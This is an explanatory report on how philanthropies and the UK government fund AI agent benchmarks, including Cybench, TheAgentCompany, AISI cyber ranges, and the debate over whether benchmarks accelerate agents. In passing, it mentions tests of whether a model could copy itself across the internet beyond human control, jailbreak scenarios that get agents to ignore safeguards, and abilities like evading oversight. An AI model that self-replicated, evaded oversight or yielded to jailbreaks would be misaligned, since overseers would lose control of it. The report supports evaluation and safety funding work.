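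LAB-Bench is an odd result of a call in which the funder objected to self-contained questions. Most of its items need only one reply from a chatbot, and it has no simulated laboratory for an agent to act in. A tester can turn it into a test of agents by giving the model search tools or sequence-analysis software. Two laboratories that provide different tools are then running somewhat different tests, even if both report a LAB-Bench score.

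BixBench, a later FutureHouse benchmark that tests the analysis of biological data, is much closer to what the call described, although its connection to the grant is unconfirmed. FutureHouse says its team started with existing analyses and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet draft questions about them. Human analysts then approved, rejected or edited each draft, and a language model helped remove duplicates. This produced 296 questions, grouped into "capsules" of three to eight. The drafts had multiple-choice options, but FutureHouse intends agents to answer mainly in their own words. Having a model write the first draft saves expert time, but it could also skew the test towards the kinds of question that models tend to write. The analysts' review would only partly correct for that, because reviewers tend to judge the questions they are given rather than look for missing ones.

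### Cybench

Liang's group at Stanford built Cybench from "capture-the-flag" competitions, in which teams of hackers race to break into deliberately vulnerable systems. Each exercise hides a string of characters, the flag, which a team can get only by finding and exploiting the weakness. In a cryptography exercise, for example, contestants might get an encrypted message and the program that produced it, and have to find the programmer's mistake.

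Cybench has 40 such tasks from four competitions. The agent works in a container (an isolated environment that testers can delete and recreate) running a version of Linux with common hacking tools. It works until it submits a flag or runs out of attempts. Scoring only requires checking whether the flag matches the correct one. The benchmark doesn't need a language model to play a colleague or grade written answers.

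The competitions also supplied a record of how hard the tasks are for people, which builders usually have to pay for. The researchers noted how long the first human team took to solve each task, and the times range from two minutes to almost 25 hours. This gives the benchmark the kind of graded range of difficulty that Open Philanthropy had wanted. However, these are the times of the fastest among many strong teams, so a typical professional would need longer. To distinguish between agents that fail, the researchers also divided tasks into subtasks, with intermediate questions leading towards the flag.

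In the first results, from August 2024, the best agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%) without the help of subtasks. No agent solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. The 11-minute figure is easier to interpret than the percentage, which depends on how many easy tasks the builders included. Human solve times give an outsider some idea of what an agent could do to a real system.

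Cybench has high construct validity for competitive hacking but less for crime. Its capture-the-flag tasks guarantee that a weakness exists and that someone can find it in a reasonable time. Real attackers have no such guarantee, and they also have to choose a target and avoid detection.

### TheAgentCompany

The grant to Carnegie Mellon was for tests of web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do at work. TheAgentCompany simulates a software firm and covers those professions and others, such as human resources. It matches the 2023 call best of the three confirmed benchmarks, because its tasks are ordinary paid work and take many steps.

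Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* dates the award to March 2024, nine months before the benchmark's release. The grant comes to about $3,100 for each of the 175 tasks, or $182 for each of the roughly 3,000 hours the team reported. Student labour costs far less than that, so writing the tasks probably used only part of the money. The rest presumably went on computing, supervision or related research.

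### Who used them

In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving said that several benchmarks from the first call, including LAB-Bench and Cybench, had already been used in pre-release testing of leading models. The British and American AI safety institutes used both to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, only a few months after LAB-Bench became public.

The institutes' reports on the two models give an idea of how much a government can learn from such a test. On Cybench, the American institute found that the upgraded Claude solved 32.5% of the tasks and the best comparison model 35%. With 40 tasks, that is 13 against 14, so the difference was a single task. It found that o1 solved 45%, or 18 tasks, against 14 for the best of the other models. Even this gap is within the range that luck in the choice of tasks could produce, if we apply the usual formula for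 the standard error and treat the scores as independent:

√(0.45 × 0.55/40 + 0.35 × 0.65/40) ≈ 11 percentage points

All the models attempted the same tasks, though, so the comparison is more precise than this. The institute also reported that o1 solved three tasks, all in cryptography, that none of the comparison models had solved. That is more useful to a defender than the average because it shows which skill improved.

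On LAB-Bench, the new Claude matched or beat human experts in two of five categories, which Coefficient Giving cited as a sign that the benchmark was close to saturation. The foundation regarded the skills LAB-Bench tests, such as designing protocols and reading figures, as precursors of dangerous abilities. A good score could therefore prompt further testing but couldn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon.

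The claim that governments used the benchmarks comes from the funder, but the institutes' published reports make it easy to check. Their use shows that testers found the benchmarks good enough to run. Coefficient Giving did not claim that a result on either benchmark had delayed a release or led a company to add a safeguard, which would be much stronger evidence that the grants had mattered. The institutes also had other tests. The British one had written its own hacking exercises, so without Cybench it would have known less about the models but could still have tested them.

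### The grants without a confirmed benchmark

Several other benchmarks match the grants in subject and in who made them. In September 2024, Narayanan's group at Princeton released CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. In March 2025, Kang's group at Illinois released CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known, severe security flaws. Liang's group released BountyBench in May 2025. It uses real software and flaws for which companies had paid rewards, so it can put a dollar value on the harm or benefit of an agent's work.

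These matches are only probable, because the grant notices do not name the benchmarks and a research group of this size usually has several projects and funders. An academic may also use one grant for a series of papers, in which case the grant can't be matched to a single benchmark. For example, the same $2.9 million could have funded both Cybench and BountyBench.

Some grants were for work other than a benchmark. Hashimoto's was for a large-scale experiment on research ideas. His group published one in September 2024, in which more than 100 researchers wrote ideas or judged them without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The judges rated the model's ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible. This finding is about the models of that time, and another laboratory would have to recruit researchers again to repeat the experiment on a newer model.

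Metaculus, a forecasting website, received a grant to run a series of tournaments between language models and people. Forecasting has an advantage over almost every other subject in the table, because the answers don't exist when the test takes place and so can't leak into the training data. But each question works only once, so the organisers have to write new ones for every round and wait for events to settle them.

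Some large awards have not even a probable match. The largest are two for cybersecurity, to New York University and Maryland, worth $3.8 million together, and $1.7 million for the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit known for repeating other scientists' experiments. The lack of a match doesn't mean these awards failed, since Coefficient Giving wrote in February 2025 that testers had used some of the funded tasks privately and that other benchmarks were still to come. Keeping tasks private makes particular sense for cyberattack, because published tasks can help attackers.

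Some teams also had plenty of time left. The Center for Open Science got its two-year grant in July 2024, so it would have been due to finish around July 2026, and academic papers often appear months after the work ends. Delay becomes a weaker excuse each month, and outsiders have almost no way to verify private use. A funder could fix this without revealing any tasks by publishing, for each grant, whether the team delivered a benchmark and how many organisations have run it.

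### What came out of the 2025 call

The second call has a much shorter list, with only two grants that Good Ventures explicitly connects to it. Both date from June 2025, and together they total $5.3 million.

The larger one gives UC Berkeley $3.39 million over three years, more than any benchmark grant traced to the first call. Dawn Song's team is to test models across the whole "kill chain", the steps of a cyberattack from studying the target to doing the damage. Cybench's tasks mostly isolate one step or a few. An agent might do well at each step separately and still fail to complete an attack, for example because it loses a password it found on the first day. Testing the whole chain would show this, but if an agent fails at the second step, the tester learns nothing about the later steps unless the team also builds ways to start in the middle.

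The other grant, $1.92 million over two years, went to Hashimoto at Stanford for better methods of measurement. Current scores can depend on factors such as style, so a model may score higher for longer or better-formatted answers even when their content is no better. The project aims to make measurements less sensitive to such factors, which could improve many benchmarks at once.

In the same month, OpenMined received $10.9 million over two years, twice as much as these two grants combined. It works on secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where an outside tester could evaluate a company's model without seeing the model or showing the company the test. Good Ventures does not name a call in its notice, so the grant does not belong in the total, but the 2025 call had listed the subject under infrastructure and access. If the award reflects the foundation's priorities, by mid-2025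 it was spending more on ways to run outside tests on companies' models than on writing new tests.

Neither benchmark grant has ended. Hashimoto's should run until about the middle of 2027 and Song's until 2028. Three years is a year longer than the 2023 call allowed, and the Berkeley team could spend some of that time fixing its benchmark if it releases it early.

### What would have existed anyway

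A grant's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For these benchmarks that difference is probably smaller than the list of products suggests, since the field was already building agent tests. The 2023 call cited four recent ones as examples of eligible projects, WebArena, Mind2Web, GAIA and MLAgentBench, and none of them had depended on the call. Some recipients had also made well-known tests before they applied. Narasimhan's group had released SWE-bench a month before the call opened, and Neubig had helped build WebArena, so both would very likely have gone on making benchmarks without the grants. The forum post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500K AI safety grants* raises a separate concern about the awards to these two professors, which is that they also develop agents.

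The dates raise a similar doubt about Cybench. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* gives July 2024 as the award date, and the benchmark came out the next month. Adapting and testing 40 hacking tasks takes longer than that. The team may have started early because it expected the money, as Open Philanthropy told applicants of a conditional approval some weeks before paying. Still, the first version must have been well under way by then, and the grant more likely mainly affected what the group did next.

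FutureHouse released LAB-Bench four months after the grant was awarded. It had a strong reason of its own to build the benchmark, since it wants to automate biology and needs to measure its progress. Without the grant, however, it might have written only a few hundred questions for internal use. Preparing more than two thousand for others to use takes a lot more work and benefits FutureHouse less directly, so I'd expect a grant to make a difference there.

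Speed also counts. Let q be the probability that the same benchmark would have appeared without the grant, d the delay in that case, and L the length of time for which the benchmark is useful. If models keep improving at the same pace either way, a late benchmark saturates on the same date as a punctual one and simply loses the first part of its useful life. The share of its value that the grant added is then

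(1 − q) + q × d/L

Suppose there was an 80% chance that a benchmark would have appeared anyway, six months later. If it stays useful for two years, the grant added 0.2 + 0.8 × 6/24, or 40% of the value. If it stays useful for only one year, the share rises to 60%. A grant that only speeds up a team's work can therefore be money well spent when benchmarks quickly stop being useful. For example, a version of LAB-Bench released in the summer of 2025 would have been too late for both of the government tests that Coefficient Giving cited.

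The grants most likely to have created something new are those for work that earns academics little credit and that companies have little reason to do, such as paying people to compete against models in forecasting tournaments or measuring human baselines. Some grants seem to have been too small, since TheAgentCompany's builders wanted a human baseline but could not afford one even with more than half a million dollars.

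Open Philanthropy could replace some of this guesswork with evidence by checking how many of the teams it turned down built their benchmarks anyway, and how much later. The comparison would be imperfect, because rejected proposals were presumably weaker on average and some may not have been worth building. But the applicants who narrowly missed out would give a reasonable estimate of both q and d.

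## Whether funded benchmarks speed up the agents they measure

In its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy acknowledged a plausible argument that the benchmarks it wanted could do harm by speeding up the arrival of very powerful and dangerous AI. It decided that the benefits outweighed this risk.

Funded benchmarks could speed up the agents they measure because a public benchmark gives developers a target. They can try ten versions of an agent, keep the one with the highest score and show the result to investors. Developers can also train agents on the benchmark's tasks. The researchers who are best at testing agents often build them too, so a grant may pay for both.

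### How a test becomes training material

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely. An agent benchmark already has the task, environment and grader that this requires. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that developers use the same environments for training and benchmarking.

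Difficulty matters a great deal in training. Some common RL methods compare several attempts at one task and reinforce whatever the better attempts did. If a model passes a task with probability p, and each attempt scores 1 or 0, the variance of the scores is

p(1 − p)

A model learns nothing from a training task that it always fails or always passes. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%. They also wanted tasks of varied difficulty, so that harder ones come within reach as the model improves. Open Philanthropy made nearly the same request in 2023, for benchmarks with a continuous scale. A benchmark that tracks gradual progress well is therefore also well suited to producing that progress through training. The very hard tasks in the 2025 call are safer in this respect, but only until agents begin to solve them occasionally.

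### Cotra's survey

Before launching the 2023 call, Ajeya Cotra asked other people in her field whether it would do harm. She worried about the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several people can act alone. The person who most overrates an action is then the most likely to take it, even if most of the others think it harmful. If ten funders each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them funds it is about 65%.

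Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for years on reducing existential risk from AI. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and the main schools of thought. She sent them a four-page draft of the call and a page on the risks and benefits, and told them she thought the work would probably bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought two benefits outweighed this. Better measurements could convince people that such AI was close, if it was, and would make it possible to tie precautions to what models can do.

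The main question was whether the call would be positive or negative, ignoring what else Cotra could do with her time. Of the 30 people who replied, 11 answered "positive", 14 "lean positive" and four "no idea". One leaned negative, and nobody chose "negative". Their first instincts were less favourable. Sixteen liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Cotra published the results on 10 November 2023, the month the call opened.

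Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. The choice of those 47 is a bigger problem than the missing replies. One commenter argued that an independent party should have run the survey, because Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, picked the recipients herself and began by telling them that she wanted to launch the call. The survey was also not anonymous, so anyone hoping for a grant had a reason to be encouraging. Cotra's husband Paul Christiano and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan were among the respondents. Cotra did say that ARC Evals, the team that became METR, could not apply because of her marriage. That exclusion is a firmer safeguard than the disclosure in the call itself.

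Four respondents let Cotra publish their comments. Nate Soares had no idea whether the call was good. He thought tests might create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once they revealed a danger. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, depending on what the money funded. He thought a $5 million project to train leading models on many game environments would be bad, but smaller training runs under about $1 million would probably be good. Jonathan Uesato was positive, and even more confident about tests of dangerous abilities, which he thought did less to advance AI in general. The 2025 call moved toward such tests. Daniel Kokotajlo was also positive, but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do.

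The survey is good evidence that the foundation did not ignore its own community, but weaker evidence about benchmarks. The draft combined the benchmark call with the broader one on real-world impacts, so nobody voted on benchmarks alone. Respondents also answered about a year before OpenAI released o1, which, according to Barber and Denain, started the current wave of RL training. In summarizing the harm, Cotra mentioned new investment and faster experiments with designs and training methods. Of the four published comments, only Habryka's mentions training on large numbers of environments, which has since become a major way companies improve agents.

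### The dispute over two grants

In July 2024 a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were developing agents: Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton, who received about $1 million, and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon, who received about $550,000. Narasimhan wrote on his LinkedIn profile that his goal was to build intelligent agents. He had also co-written ReAct, an agent design that Open Philanthropy listed in its call as an example of work it would not fund. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main project was OpenDevin, an open-source software agent later renamed OpenHands.

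Open Philanthropy had anticipated the objection that funded benchmarks speed up agents. Max Nadeau, who helped write the call for proposals, said in the November 2023 webinar that teams would put some effort into building agents good enough to show what existing models could do, but he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

TheAgentCompany, the benchmark that came out of Neubig's grant, largely supports his view. Xu and colleagues spent about 3,000 hours on the tasks and ran twelve models on OpenHands instead of designing a new agent. But those runs also gave the developers of OpenHands a detailed record of how their program failed at office work. The team published its experiments, so rival developers could learn from the same record. The grant notice mentions only a benchmark, though one forum user thought the grant was directly funding OpenDevin.

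Owen Cotton-Barratt, who gave the fullest reply, thought a funder could reasonably pay for the good part of a mixed body of work, especially since it's unusually easy to check whether someone has built a good benchmark. The money might subsidise harmful work or draw the researchers' attention away from it. He expected the new benchmarks mostly to replace about equally good ones as targets for developers, but thought they would give the world some understanding of what was happening that it wouldn't otherwise have. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants, because he suspected that most such projects turn out underwhelming.

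The original poster also asked whether the amounts were reasonable, given that Epoch AI was offering about $100,000 for a six-month contract to lead a mathematics benchmark. Cotton-Barratt thought the grants were somewhat high but fairly normal for academia. He wrote that the salaries of the people doing the key work would come to much less, but that a funder can't easily pay for that work alone unless it manages the project itself. The Epoch AI figure also excludes the cost of computing and the rest of the team.

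Another commenter valued the grants as a way to make AI safety more attractive to academics. This commenter thought $1.5 million would probably not be worth spending if it brought one extra person into the field a year later, but almost certainly would be if it brought in ten, at $150,000 each. The estimate excludes any value from the benchmarks themselves, and it holds only if people who learn to test agents go on to work on safety.

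### What developers train on now

Software engineering provides the clearest evidence of what happens to a successful benchmark. SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark from Narasimhan's group, scores each repair by running the program's own tests. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes how researchers moved from fixed, hand-made test sets like SWE-bench to generating training tasks automatically, with one project reaching about a million environments.

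Three of the earlier training sets share authors with the funded teams or with SWE-bench, according to the bibliographies of *ScienceIDE* and *SWE-Next* (2026). *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the sizes of two of them.

| Training set | Where the tasks come from | Shared authors |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 tasks from problems reported in 11 Python projects | Neubig |
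| R2E-Gym | Past changes to code, with existing or generated tests | Koushik Sen, who led a funded Berkeley project |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 tasks made by planting bugs in 128 projects | Four authors of SWE-bench, but not Narasimhan |

The grant notices describe benchmarks, so the table is evidence that the people and skills overlap, not that grant money pays for training. The forum poster was still right that the same people make both benchmarks and training tasks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the people who make widely used benchmarks are probably also the best at making training tasks. A grant that teaches students to write good tests therefore also prepares them for jobs at companies that sell training environments, which weakens the recruitment argument.

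*Confucius Code Agent* (2025) reports that training on SWE-smith's tasks significantly improves agents' benchmark scores. Shared formats also make it easy to move from testing agents to training them. The training system described in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on a language model, accepts the formats of R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and the benchmark Multi-SWE-bench. It scores an attempt much as a benchmark would, by checking whether the right tests change from failing to passing. Prime Intellect, which developed the model, also offers outsiders bounties for building training environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks.

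Nadeau's answer doesn't address this problem. A team that spends all its time on measurement can still produce excellent training material, because the tasks and graders it builds can also be used to train agents.

But free tasks save a leading company very little. Barber and Denain give typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per training task. At those prices, TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks would cost a developer $35,000 to $350,000. They also cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a year. Open Philanthropy's $25 million is 2.5% of $1 billion. Free tasks mean more to a university or a small open-source developer. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) points out that most software training sets draw on existing public code, which would have been available without any grant.

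A benchmark might have more influence by drawing attention to a kind of work. Kourabi and Patel (2026), industry analysts who had already predicted that reinforcement learning would drive progress, attribute recent major gains to using more computing power for it. Developers must choose what to train on, and the founder of one supplier told Barber and Denain that developers favour work that is valuable and quantifiable. Open Philanthropy had paid people to make valuable work quantifiable. TheAgentCompany's simulated office also closely resembles the copies of workplace software that developers now buy for training.

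That resemblance doesn't mean anyone copied it. Companies hoping to sell agents to offices had reason to build such environments anyway, so Cotton-Barratt's point about replacement is strong here. It is weaker for abilities with little commercial use, such as carrying out a complete cyberattack or evading human oversight, where a public benchmark could provide training material that the market would have been slow to produce. The case for accepting the risk of acceleration is therefore better for the office and software benchmarks than for some of the dangerous abilities that the 2025 call put first. No published measurement isolates how much any of the funded benchmarks sped up agents.

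### What it costs to keep tasks private

Open Philanthropy also suggested, in the slides in *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, that teams could avoid some of the risk by not releasing their benchmarks. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving offered to fund guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous abilities into targets for developers.

Hiding only the tasks protects a benchmark's scores more than it slows the agents' progress. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website and around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks. A team that publishes its environment but keeps its tasks secret gives away what may be the most expensive part, and developers can write their own tasks for it. Even if the team hides both, developers can still learn from its published scores which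 abilities people care about. Hiding the scores as well would defeat the original purpose of the 2023 call, which was to help experts agree about what agents can do.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. If each of n groups has an independent chance d of noticing a particular fault, the chance that at least one notices it is

1 − (1 − d)^n

If each group independently had a 10% chance of finding the fault, twenty groups would find it 88% of the time and two groups 19% of the time. Real groups tend to notice the same things, so having more groups helps less than this, but it still helps. Outsiders also have to trust the owner of an unpublished benchmark about who has seen the tasks. For example, Coefficient Giving noted that OpenAI had access to the unpublished FrontierMath benchmark when it reported o3's score.

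The second call's compromise was to publish some tasks and hold back a representative set. This works poorly for the very small benchmarks that the first call allowed. Suppose a team publishes 100 tasks and hides 20, and a model's true success rate is 50% on both. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

√(0.25/100 + 0.25/20) ≈ 12 percentage points

The model could gain 15 points from having seen the public tasks, and the team would struggle to tell this gain from luck. Hiding more tasks would help, but outsiders could then check and repair fewer tasks.

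The owner of private tasks also has to make all the repairs. Because TheAgentCompany's code and data are public, any user can fix a broken checker and share the fix, and *TheMCPCompany* could build on the same office instead of starting again. For ordinary office work, these benefits probably outweigh the small amount of training material that publication adds. For cyberattack tasks, a team could share the hidden tasks with a few government institutes and independent testers, who could check one another's work and divide the repairs. Someone would still have to decide whom to admit and keep the tasks secure for as long as the group used them, possibly for years after the grant ended.

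## How governments commission agent evaluations

A government that tests AI models itself can manage private benchmarks more easily than a university team whose grant has run out, because it can keep the tasks on its own machines and repair them with its own staff. The British government has bought AI evaluations from outside suppliers since at least early 2024. It also runs several grant schemes with similar names, most of which pay for research and don't require a benchmark. The schemes are easiest to tell apart by what the recipient must deliver, which may be a set of tasks with a working scorer or only a report.

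Most of these schemes belong to UK AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT awards AISI's contracts and publishes notices of them, so outsiders can look up the prices even when the tasks are secret.

### A bounty for tests of autonomous agents

In November 2024 AISI offered to pay outsiders for tests of how well models work independently. Among other things, it wanted to measure whether a system could copy itself across the internet, where people might lose control of it. It also wanted agent scaffolds, the programs around a model that give it tools, prompt it and help it recover from errors. A poor scaffold makes a model look less capable than it is, so a government testing the model may underestimate the danger.

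Applicants submitted a design, which a member of AISI's technical staff reviewed. Those with promising designs then received £2,000 for computing, agreed a timetable and built their evaluations, with feedback along the way. AISI paid the full bounty only if the finished evaluation met its criteria.

*Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*, the original announcement by Wang, Arbeid and colleagues, left the size of the payments to AISI's discretion. AISI later published a guide price of £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. It also extended the deadline by two weeks, to 14 December, because more people were interested than it had expected. The guide price implies 30 to 75 hours of work per task, if the lower hourly rate applies to the lower payment and the higher rate to the higher payment. TheAgentCompany's tasks took about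 17 hours each to develop, so AISI seems to have wanted more elaborate tasks.

A pure bounty would have made builders bear the whole risk of rejection. Under AISI's rules, someone whose design failed lost only the time spent writing it. Someone whose finished task failed had received the £2,000 but was not paid for their labour, which would come to £5,000 to £10,000 for fifty hours at the guide price. AISI promised to tell builders as early as it could how likely they were to be paid, which would let some of them stop before doing more unpaid work.

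Paying by the hour creates a different problem, because a slow builder would earn more than a fast one for the same task. AISI said it would consider the development time *required*, as well as quality, so its staff had to estimate how long each task should have taken. This is presumably easier for a familiar kind of hacking exercise than for a new kind of test.

AISI offered to buy or license scaffolds, and a licence would let the developer keep using and selling the scaffold. Separate guidance covered ownership of the evaluations. Builders could submit work until 15 March 2025. It is unclear how many tasks AISI accepted or whether it has released any of them, so there is little evidence about whether the bounty was good value.

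### Contracts for simulated networks

AISI gave much larger sums to companies that build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where people or agents can practise attacks. Hack the Box, known for its hacking exercises, won a £590,500 contract in December 2024 for scenarios based on critical national infrastructure (DSIT, 2025). The following month, SpecOpsInc of Seattle won a £999,600 contract for company networks (DSIT, 2025).

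In both cases a benchmark was exactly what the government was buying. The suppliers didn't have to build an agent, but they did have to deliver:

- a design for a complex network that works with AISI's Inspect framework;
- tasks inside that network for an agent to attempt;
- a solver for each task, to prove that a solution exists;
- an automatic grader that gives details of how far the agent got;
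- human baselines, and an estimate of the expertise each task requires.

If the solver stops working after AISI updates some software, staff know that the update broke the task before they blame a model for failing it. DSIT put human baselines in the specification, so every bidder had to include them in the price.

DSIT also told suppliers not to test the tasks on any model with logging. A supplier that tries out a task on a commercial model sends the task to the model's developer, who might keep it and later train on it. The ban protects the tasks from leaking, but it makes it harder for suppliers to check whether the tasks are too easy for today's best models.

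Under DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), the redacted order form for the contract, Hack the Box could invoice the department after an initial set-up phase and then after the successful completion of each scenario. Missing two agreed deliverables or milestones in one month counted as a critical failure.

The timetables were short. Hack the Box's order form allowed less than three months, from 2 January to 31 March 2025, although the later award notice lists an end date of 30 June. SpecOpsInc's contract ran for 48 days, at about £20,800 a day. A company could hardly design and build complex networks and find people to attempt the tasks in that time without adapting existing work. SpecOpsInc may also have started preparing after the award in January, two months before its contract began.

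AISI now has two ranges that match the subjects of these contracts. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The ranges are probably connected to the contracts, but this is unconfirmed because AISI says it built the corporate range, "The Last Ones", itself.

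Counting completed steps gives the kind of gradual score that Open Philanthropy wanted in 2023. An agent that completes 20 of 32 steps has failed to finish the attack, but it is clearly more dangerous than one that completes three. The seven models did better when AISI let them use more computing power, and the researchers did not see the gains level off. A score on these ranges therefore needs to be reported with how much computing power the agent was allowed.

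Even with that much room at the top, the ranges are already becoming easier for the best models. AISI reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in six attempts out of ten, and the industrial one, which no model had solved before, in three out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack three times out of ten. With so few attempts, the standard error of the difference between the two models is

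√(0.6 × 0.4/10 + 0.3 × 0.7/10) ≈ 21 percentage points

The 30-point gap could well be due to chance. The more important result is that either model finished at all, because a defender has to worry about an attacker who succeeds even once.

### How small contracts grew into a large one

DSIT bought its early evaluations without competition. In January 2024 it made a direct award of £128,770 to GraySwan AI, an American security company, for research that included measuring cyberattack ability (DSIT, 2024). The next month it paid Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research organisation, £155,012 for suites of evaluation tasks. DSIT justified the lack of competition in *Creating suites of tasks ('evals')* (2024) by saying that only Rethink Priorities could do the work, for technical reasons that it did not explain.

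Both suppliers then won larger contracts in competitions. DSIT (2024) lists £440,000 for Grey Swan Security, apparently the same company, for four months' work that year. The company was to write hacking exercises that would stay private, and benchmark scenarios to test how easily an attacker can get an agent to ignore its safeguards. These scenarios are jailbreak tests, which Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder, had refused to fund under its first call. DSIT (2025) lists £545,000 for Rethink Priorities to design capture-the-flag exercises that each test one of the skills a cyberattack requires.

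These were small sums beside what came next. On 1 July 2025 DSIT signed a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK for research and evaluations on cyberattack and autonomous capabilities. The department had first estimated the value at £2.5 million. It received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives the weights it used to choose between them:

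score = 0.7 × quality + 0.2 × price + 0.1 × social value

A bidder who scored ten points higher on quality gained seven points overall. A rival would have needed to score 35 points higher on price to offset that gain, so a cheap but mediocre bid had little chance of winning.

Rethink Priorities received about £5.7 million of the £7.9 million in the seven contracts described so far, or nearly three quarters. This may be because it did good work and AISI knew it. But an organisation that has already delivered tasks in AISI's formats also has an advantage over newcomers, and Rethink Priorities got its first opportunity without competing. DSIT's 2024 contract with Grey Swan referred to building on existing work, which suggests a similar advantage. The largest award is easier to defend than the early ones because it attracted 18 bids.

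The partner contract covers both evaluations and research, so only part of the £5 million pays for benchmark-like work, and the notice gives no breakdown. A broad contract could still be better for maintaining benchmarks than a contract for a single product, if AISI asks its partner to repair old tasks as well as write new ones.

Managing suppliers also costs money. DSIT hired the consultancy Capgemini as a "Strategic Business Partner" from December 2024 to March 2025, partly to help AISI contract evaluation developers. DSIT (2025) gives the price as £1,875,000, more than the combined price of the two cyber ranges. The work also included researching and consulting the AI market, and some of the money may have gone to people who built evaluations, so not all of it counts as administration.

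In January 2025 DSIT also gave suppliers advance notice of a possible three-year purchasing arrangement worth £19.5 million. *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) lists autonomous systems, cyber misuse and human studies among the services AISI wanted, but DSIT said it was not obliged to go ahead. The figure is the amount AISI was considering spending on outside research and testing, so it does not belong in any total of money spent.

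### Grants that sound as if they pay for benchmarks

AISI's Systemic Safety Grants focus more on society's resilience to AI than on testing models. AISI awarded 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each. Judging by the titles in AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, six of the 20 projects concern AI agents, and only two of those evaluate them. One, at Oxford, studies the safety of agents that operate a computer, and the other, at King's College London, studies how groups of agents cooperate. Other projects cover risk training for union workers, AI in hospitals and the privacy of wearable devices. Either of these two evaluation projects might produce a benchmark, but AISI announced the programme as independent research and did not require grantees to produce one.

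More than 150 outside reviewers considered over 300 applicants and shortlisted 82. An expert panel assessed the shortlist, and AISI made the final choice. Fewer than 7% of the applicants got a grant. This process drew on far more opinions than Open Philanthropy's, which relied on a few staff members, but it was an expensive way to distribute £4 million.

AISI launched another scheme, the Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025, with £50,000 to £200,000 per project. It covers "tools, evaluations, and mitigations", so teams could propose agent benchmarks but didn't have to. AISI had priority research areas but would also consider proposals outside them. AISI (2025) required applicants to offer research that would not happen without the money, though applicants have an incentive to say this even when it is untrue.

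AISI originally planned to pay Challenge Fund grants at the end of each project, after approving a final report, with earlier instalments only in some cases. This would have kept many teams out. A university spending £200,000 evenly over a year, for example, would have had to find the whole sum first. After three months and more than a hundred applications, AISI responded to feedback from potential applicants by switching to monthly payments in arrears, which it said would help smaller organisations in particular. The same university could now claim its first payment after spending about £16,700, and if AISI took a month to pay each claim, it would owe the university no more than about £33,000 at any time. AISI also clarified which costs were eligible and updated the fund's research areas to match its own research agenda.

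The Alignment Project, another AISI fund, supports research on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. A grantee may need to write a test to show that a method works, but that test would be a by-product of the research.

| AISI scheme | Money | What the recipient owes | Is a benchmark the deliverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, 2024–25 | £3,000 to £15,000 per task, plus £2,000 for computing | A working evaluation or scaffold | Yes, for the evaluations |
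| Cyber range contracts, 2025 | £590,500 and £999,600 | Networks, tasks, solvers, graders and human baselines | Yes |
| Research and evaluations partner, 2025 | £5 million | Evaluations and research | In part |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | Research on risks to society | No |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Research in AISI's priority areas or related ones | No, but a team may propose one |
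| Alignment Project | Varies by project | Research on alignment | No |

### Paying someone to keep the test running

All the AISI schemes in the table pay for work that is completed and handed over. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate British public body that funds ambitious research, wants a test that stays open. In its *Request for Proposal* (March 2026), ARIA sought a partner to design, build, operate and maintain an "Arena" where agents interact. The Arena is part of Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme on how agents with no reason to trust each other can work together securely.

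The Arena is to host both benchmarks and challenges. ARIA uses "benchmark" for a self-contained test that anyone can download and run on one agent, and "challenge" for a live session between several agents, each with a task to do and security rules to follow. One of ARIA's ideas is, roughly, to give two companies' agents a private list of customers each and award them points for finding out which customers they have in common. They lose points if either learns anything else about the other's list. Cryptographers already know ways of doing this, so the exercise tests whether the agents will think of using one.

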